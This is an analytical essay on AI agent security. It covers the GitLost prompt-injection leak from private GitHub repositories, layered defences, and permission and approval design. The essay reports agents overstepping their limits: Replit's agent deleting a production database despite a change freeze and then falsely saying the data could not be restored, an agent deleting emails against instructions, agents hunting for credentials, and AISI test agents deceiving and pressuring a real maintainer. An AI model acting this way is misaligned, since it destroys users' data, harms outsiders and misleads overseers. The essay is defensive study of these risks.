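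The token made the leak possible. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent's GitHub tools can by default read the current repository and public ones. To let them read other private repositories, the operator must supply an additional token or GitHub App. Another setting can restrict the tools to particular repositories, but without it they can use everything the token covers. If the operator restricts the tools to the current repository, the agent can't use them to fetch a private file from another one.

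Several developers therefore argued that Noma had found its own mistake, not a flaw in GitHub. The researchers had created a token with broad access and given it to an agent that answers strangers, against GitHub's advice to grant as little access as possible. mcp.directory accepts the point about the token but replies that any such demonstration has to set up the condition it tests. It would be useful to know how many organisations have connected a similar token to an agent that outsiders can reach, but mcp.directory can only guess.

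The developers are right about the cause. But operators often make mistakes with tokens, and GitHub's design lacked a layer that would have caught this one. GitHub Next had acknowledged that the integrity filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos", because the system recorded which data was private but didn't enforce any rule about it.

The missing rule is simple. Let S(agent) be the set of secrecy tags on the agent, where each tag stands for a private source it may read. Let S(destination) be the tags on the place it wants to write to. GitHub Next's model allows the write only if

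S(agent) ⊆ S(destination).

A public comment thread has no secrecy tags, so an agent with a tag for a private repository couldn't post anything there, even a harmless answer about postcodes. The shop would have to use one agent for public issues and another for private code.

GitHub's public response to GitLost was limited. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma had told GitHub about the flaw and published with GitHub's knowledge. GitHub did not reply to questions from The Register, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma had proposed a warning in the documentation about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it.

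To address the underlying problem, GitHub had already announced in March 2026 that it would add controls based on whether a repository is public or private. Drawing on other coverage, Rojas reports that the October release included enclaves designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories, but he doesn't describe any test of them against an attack like GitLost.

### Why the layers do not simply multiply

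Multiplying the layers' failure rates can make the overall risk look smaller than it is. An example with invented numbers shows why.

In one month, the shop's assistant receives 1,000 hostile calls, and its records contain 50 hostile documents, such as false delivery notes. The caller check admits 1% of the calls, and a filter lets through half of the documents. The model complies with 20% of the hostile text that reaches it, and the tool scope permits 10% of the harmful actions the model then attempts.

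The expected number of harmful actions from calls is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2,

and from documents it is

50 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

The total is 0.7 a month, or about eight a year. The caller check applies only to calls and the document filter only to delivery notes, while the model and the tool scope affect both. Multiplying all four rates and applying the result to all 1,050 hostile texts would give about 0.1 a month, which is too low because no text has to pass all four controls.

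The table shows what happens if the shop makes one control ten times stricter and leaves the others alone.

| Control made ten times stricter | Harm from calls | Harm from documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Caller check | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Document filter | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Tool scope | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Even the strictest caller check can't bring the total below 0.5. A narrower tool scope reduces both kinds of harm. A model that complied a tenth as often would have the same effect, but the shop has little control over the model's behavior and can narrow the scope itself.

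The caller check still matters in this example. Without it, all 1,000 hostile calls would reach the model, and the shop could expect 20.5 harmful actions a month. Adding the check prevents about 20 of them, and making it ten times stricter prevents another 0.18. An operator with no caller check should add one, but once it has a good one, it will gain more by working on something else.

The percentages also apply only if attackers don't know which actions the scope permits. If every attacker asked for a permitted action, a scope that permits 10% of harmful actions would stop none of them, and the expected total would be 7 a month instead of 0.7. The GitLost request was within its workflow's scope, which allowed both reading the file and posting a comment. A narrower scope still limits what such attackers can do, but a count of blocked actions overstates the protection.

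### Settings and credentials that several layers share

Even when hostile text has to pass two layers in turn, multiplying their failure rates is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose an agent obeys 10% of hostile texts and a reviewer misses 10% of harmful proposals. If the failures are independent, 1% of the texts get past both. If the same texts mislead both, 10% get through and the reviewer stops none of them.

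The true figure for a given system is probably in between. GitHub's reviewing agent has different instructions from the working agent, but by default both run on the same AI engine, and the reviewer reads the original prompt too. A reviewer built on another company's model might make different mistakes. A conventional scanner would work differently, but one that looks for passwords would not have noticed the private file in GitLost.

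Other layers share a setting, as in GitHub's design, where the firewall and the link sanitiser use the same list of domains. If the shop adds a file-sharing service so that its agent can download test data, the firewall allows traffic to that service and the sanitiser keeps links to it in issues. An outsider who can store files there can then post a link to one in an issue, and the agent can follow it. A single list is easier to maintain than two, but a careless entry weakens both layers.

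The role check and the integrity filter both depend on people's standing in the repository, even though the role check concerns who starts a run and the filter concerns who wrote the text. GitHub Next concedes that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still count the attacker's comments as approved. The same account would also normally pass the role check.

Operators can create a similar weakness by reusing a credential. Several examples in GitHub's guide to working across repositories use the same token name for copying code, the agent's reading tools and the later writes. If a company uses one token for all three, that token must be able to write. Only a setting in the surrounding software then stops the reading tools from writing, and a bug there could let the agent write. If the reading tools had a separate, read-only token, GitHub would refuse the write even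 if that software failed.

All the containers also share a virtual machine, so the isolation between them depends on that machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) and a few trusted programs. GitHub warns that if this level fails, the guarantees above it may not hold. In the October release, agents can run in very small virtual machines of their own, which share less with the other components.

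Limits on quantity are useful when the causes of failure are hard to predict, because they restrict the damage whatever the cause. GitHub's default spending limit of $10 per run, which Rojas describes, would cap the charge for each run in an attack like the one in GitInject that ran up the owner's bill. An attacker who could start a thousand runs could still cost the owner $10,000, so the shop would also need a limit on the number of runs. A limit of one comment would not have stopped GitLost, because one comment was enough to publish the file.

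GitHub logs network traffic, tool calls and requests to the model, so an investigator can reconstruct what happened. mcp.directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered it. In GitLost, an alert that only notified someone might have arrived after the comment was public. It would be more useful if it also held the comment until a person had read it.

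### Two rules for choosing what to remove

GitLost required the agent to have several powers at once, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. In 2025, the software developer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta". As Isbarov and colleagues summarise it, the agent can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally.

The Noma workflow had all three. The agent received the request in text from an outsider, used its broad token to read a private file, and published the contents in a public comment. Removing any one of the three would have prevented the leak.

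The task determines which power to remove. The shop's issue agent has to read what outsiders write and reply to them, so it should lose access to private repositories. An agent that summarises private code for employees should keep that access and lose the ability to post in public. The rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how likely a model is to obey an injected instruction.

The trifecta's main weakness is that it covers only leaks. An agent with no private data can still do harm by changing something. Some of the attacks by Isbarov and colleagues only made an agent overlook a flaw in a code review, which requires neither private data nor a way to send it out. Their description of the trifecta as "the precondition for prompt injection attacks" is therefore too strong.

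Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, allows an agent no more than two of three powers. These resemble the trifecta, but the third includes changing things as well as communicating externally, so the rule covers more cases. For example, it would flag an agent that reads a supplier's email and can alter the payout account, even if that agent never sends a message.

But two of these powers can be enough to cause harm. Suppose an agent reads public issues and can edit the shop's public help page. It has no access to private data or payments, so it satisfies the rule. An outsider might still get it to replace the support telephone number with a fraudster's. In another passage, Microsoft gives stricter advice. It recommends treating a workflow that reads untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it also has any of the following: secrets, file-reading tools or external communication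 channels.

The Rule of Two is also too strict for some useful agents. The shop's support assistant reads courier notes, has access to orders and issues refunds, so it has all three powers. The rule treats an assistant that can only refund one order up to its price the same as one that can empty the payment account. A check on the order number and amount may be enough for the first assistant, but for the second, the shop would need to have a person approve each payment or remove one of the powers.

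Both rules also depend on the operator recognising which powers an agent has. In GitHub's design, a workflow described as read-only can still communicate through another job that publishes its proposals, so the operator has to count that job's powers too.

Deciding what counts as private is no easier. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, argues that a private repository was always an organisational boundary rather than a security one, and that it worked as long as everyone reading the code was an employee. Developers may have left internal notes in such repositories because they assumed only employees would read them. Once an agent that reads outsiders' text can also read the repository, those notes need the same protection as any other secret.

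### Which layer should carry the most weight

OpenClaw's developers put identity first, tool scope next and the model last. That order suits a personal assistant, whose owner can list the few people allowed to call it. Identity checks give less protection to an agent that answers public issues, because outsiders write much of what it reads even when only maintainers can start it.

A public workflow should therefore rely most on limiting the scope of the agent's credentials. In the invented example, this was the shop's most effective control because it applied to both calls and documents. In GitLost, a token limited to one repository would have prevented the leak even if an outsider had started the workflow, the filters had missed the request and the model had followed it.

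How narrow the scope should be depends on whose rights it is based on. In the earlier finance example, an agent could use only the rights its caller also held. That rule might not have prevented GitLost, because the caller was whoever assigned the issue, and a maintainer who assigned it may well be entitled to read the private repository.

Another commenter, quoted by mcp.directory, argues that an agent should never have permissions that the user it deals with lacks. For an agent that answers issues, that user is the issue's author. While preparing a public reply, the agent could use only the rights that it and the author both have. If the author is a stranger who can't read the private repository, the agent couldn't read it either.

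This barely restricts the postcode workflow, because a stranger can already read the public code and comment on the issue. It would be too strict for an agent that repairs the bug, since a stranger can't change the shop's code. The shop could let that agent prepare a change with held-back writes and have a maintainer read it before another job applies it. Whether a bad change gets through would then depend on how carefully she reads it.

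## When the caller is trusted and the agent exceeds its task

An agent can do damage without any attacker. It may delete the wrong records or spend money its owner did not want to spend, even though an authorised caller made an honest request and nobody tampered with the text the agent read. The caller check worked correctly here, so the protection has to come from limits on what the agent can do.

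### Three kinds of trust

"I trust this assistant" can mean several things. The speaker may trust the caller to be who she says she is and to ask for nothing improper. He may trust the agent's competence, its ability to understand a request and carry it out correctly. Or he may trust the agent's aims, expecting it to pursue what the caller wants by means she would accept.

Caller control addresses only whether to trust the caller. When a customer logs in, the shop learns whose account the request came from, but not whether the assistant will pick the right order. The login would work the same way if the shop replaced the assistant's model with a much worse one.

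Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. One is prompt injection, and the other three need no attacker. One of these is an honest mistake, a failure of competence in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. Another is misalignment, a failure of aims in which the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

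The remaining reason, overeager behaviour, is harder to classify. The agent understands the user's goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would allow. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials. The search was competent and served the user's goal, but nobody had given the agent those credentials for this task.

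Better models don't necessarily solve this problem. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. An operator may therefore still need the same limits on a new model, even with good reason to trust its competence more than the old one's.

In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a company's invoice agent notices that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, so a check on the call's arguments could let the payment through. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract, and the company asked the agent only to process invoices. OpenAI expects that an employee would refer the question to someone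 else, and that a conventional program would stop because the renewal matches none of its rules. The agent needs a limit set by its task, like the one in the earlier finance example.

### Wide powers for a single owner

Someone who runs an assistant on her own computer may see little reason for such limits. She already holds every right she lends to the assistant, so nobody gains new access, and OpenClaw's defaults are designed for this kind of operator. Much of the assistant's value lies in handling requests she can't foresee, such as rebooking a flight one day and sorting three years of photographs the next, and every tool she removes rules out some future request. If something goes wrong, the loss is hers, and people are generally free to take risks with their own property.

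Companies have reached similar conclusions about their own staff. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It says this has made its developers more productive. OpenAI says controls that obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight, in which case a strict rule may make them less safe.

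This argument fails because the owner's rights don't determine what the agent should do. She has the right to delete all her email, but she may not want it deleted.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, had this problem in February 2026. According to ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails*, she asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports her explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit into the model's input.

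Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete them. The caller owned the mailbox and was an expert on AI alignment. Her instruction failed because it existed only as text in the model's input. If the agent's credential had let it read emails but not delete them, it could still have made the suggestions she wanted.

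Other people share the risk with the owner. An assistant with access to her mail can disclose what they told her in confidence and write to strangers in her name. She may also pass on somebody else's instructions without realising it. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt that looked like a routine task. Claude sent the employee's credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 repetitions of the prompt. The request came from an authorised caller, and Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped this.

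The owner's argument justifies giving the assistant a wide range of tools over its lifetime, but not making all of them available for every task. If the software grants permissions task by task, she keeps most of the variety and accepts some delay when a task turns out to need more permissions.

### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit lets people build applications by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using it to build an application for that community. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. SaaStr reports that the database contained 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

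Lemkin was an authorised caller, and he had told the agent not to make changes. Fortune (2025) reports that a freeze on all changes was in force. According to SaaStr, he had given eleven warnings in capital letters, and heise's *Artificial intelligence* says the project's instruction file forbade changes without explicit permission. After the database appeared to be empty, the agent still ran a command that altered it. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, which he recovered from a backup. heise describes the application as a demonstration that contained real data, and reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

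Most of these details come from Lemkin and his company, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but this is poor evidence of the cause, since its statements about the backup were false.

At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. The agent needed write access for its ordinary work, which also let it destroy the live data. If the databases had been separate and the agent's credential had worked only on the development one, it could not have deleted the live data, however the model interpreted the warnings. Tom's Hardware quoted Masad as saying that Replit had begun separating the databases "to prevent this categorically".

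Replit's *Development and production databases* sets out the current rule. The agent can create and change tables in the development database. It can read production data through a regularly updated copy but can't change it, so it can still investigate a fault that appears only with live data. The main drawback is that the owner has to correct live records herself.

The agent can still affect the live database indirectly. When the owner publishes a new version of the application, Replit applies the agent's changes to the table structure, which may include deleting a column that contains data. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the owner test them on a copy and waits for her approval. The protection then depends on how carefully she reads the warning. Some older applications may still use one database for both development and production.

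### AISI's cyber tests

Replit's agent destroyed its own user's data. In tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, agents acted against people unconnected to the task.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave each agent a cybersecurity challenge to solve in a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

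AISI ran Mythos 5 in 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35, so about one in five Mythos 5 runs included such an action. This rate is a poor guide to how often the behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

The conditions also differed from ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour. The task was a difficult hacking challenge, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude there was no solution within the intended scope. Nobody told the agents not to deceive outsiders. AISI says the models are not commercially available in these configurations, and it sees no clear sign of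 similar activity outside testing. But the faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the information they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

Scientific American points out that the agents did not break out of AISI's sandboxes. AISI itself was the caller, so a check on the caller would not have stopped them. Their permissions were wider than the task required. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. Because agents can both download tools from GitHub and post messages there, a list of permitted websites is not enough for this task, and the controls should also allow downloads and block posts.

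It is hard to say which kind of trust failed. The agents were trying to complete the task AISI had set, and AISI can't yet tell when they recognised that their targets were real. Their behaviour is closest to what Anthropic's list calls overeager. But an agent that deceives a stranger to finish its task uses means its caller would reject, which also counts as a failure of aims as defined above. When Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice, it was using a narrower definition that requires the model to have a goal of its own.

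In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that agents had reached real systems during tests. OpenAI's case involved an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to headlines in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

### Asking a person to approve

A common response to such cases is to have a person approve each sensitive action. This is per-call authorisation with a human making the decision. A person can consider whether an action fits what she wanted, which is hard to write down as a rule.

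How well the shop's manager can judge depends on what the program shows her. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it would change and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. She learns almost nothing from a prompt that reads "allow the refund tool". If the prompt shows that the agent would refund £38 on order 4417 and that the customer asked about order 4471, she can see that the order numbers differ.

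The program should take these facts from the proposed call and the shop's records. If the agent's model writes the description and has confused the two orders, it will probably describe the refund as correct. Similarly, Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its automatic classifier because arguments in them could lead the classifier to make a bad decision.

The approver also has to understand the action. Anthropic's Claude Code adds plain-language explanations to complex commands. Anthropic doesn't rely on approval in Claude Cowork, its product for general office work, because many Cowork users couldn't judge a command. Cowork instead runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. One setting lets the agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them.

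Even people who understand the commands may stop reading them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls this "approval fatigue". Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. This suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

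Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a special environment. Once in each session, the program replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, which decides for the user whether to allow an action. The table shows how often the testers and the classifier caught the dangerous commands. Two of the four figures are derived from Anthropic's totals.

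| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve would have added little, because the testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is about 5%, a lower rate than on the other commands. The testers' attention also declined during a session. They caught about 17% of the commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

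These results probably exaggerate how careless people are with their own work. The testers had no live data to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and users may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

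Sandboxing reduces the number of permission requests, because the agent needs permission only for actions that cross the sandbox's boundary. In Anthropic's internal use, it cut these prompts by 84%. If attention declines as it did in the experiment, users will probably read the remaining prompts more carefully. But the testers missed most dangerous commands even early on, so the sandbox helps more by blocking many harmful actions whether or not anyone is paying attention.

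Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans from 14 August 2026. In an earlier test, its classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. Judging consent is difficult for the same reason as working out a task's limits from a vague request. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

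Human review works better when the reviewer has a reason to look closely. The maintainer in the AISI case was responsible for the project and was examining a complete change rather than one in a long series of commands. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the work affects other teams.

### What narrow limits cost

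Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies complete about 25% more pull requests. This gives some idea of how much constant approval slows work, but the teams that chose auto mode may have been more productive already, and a count of pull requests doesn't measure their value.

Isolation also has drawbacks. Anthropic first ran the whole Cowork agent inside the virtual machine, so any startup failure in the machine made the product unusable. It later moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent's activity.

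A simple comparison can help an owner decide whether to keep a particular power. Let b be what the power is worth to her each month, p the chance that the agent misuses it in a month, and L the loss if it does. She should keep it if

b > p × L.

Suppose that letting an assistant delete emails saves her 5 minutes a month, and that recovering from a wrongly emptied inbox would take 10 hours. The permission is worth keeping only if the chance of such a mistake is below 5/600, or 1 in 120, each month. If she can restore deleted emails from a folder in 20 minutes, she can accept a chance of up to 1 in 4. Making an action reversible can therefore be a good alternative to forbidding it. Reversibility doesn't help with disclosures, since nobody can take back a confidential email once a stranger has read it.

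By this measure, Replit's separation of databases was an easy decision. The agent rarely needs to change live data, a mistake can destroy a company's records, and the agent can still do most of its work with the read-only copy. But a coding agent should have write access to its own project folder, because it can do little without that access and version control can usually undo its mistakes.

The owner may also leave out losses to other people when she estimates L. The executives in SaaStr's database and the maintainer in AISI's tests had no say in what the agents could do. An owner can reasonably decide how much to risk with her own files, but when an agent can send messages, publish code or change other people's records, the service that hosts those records should set its own limits, as Replit now does for production data.
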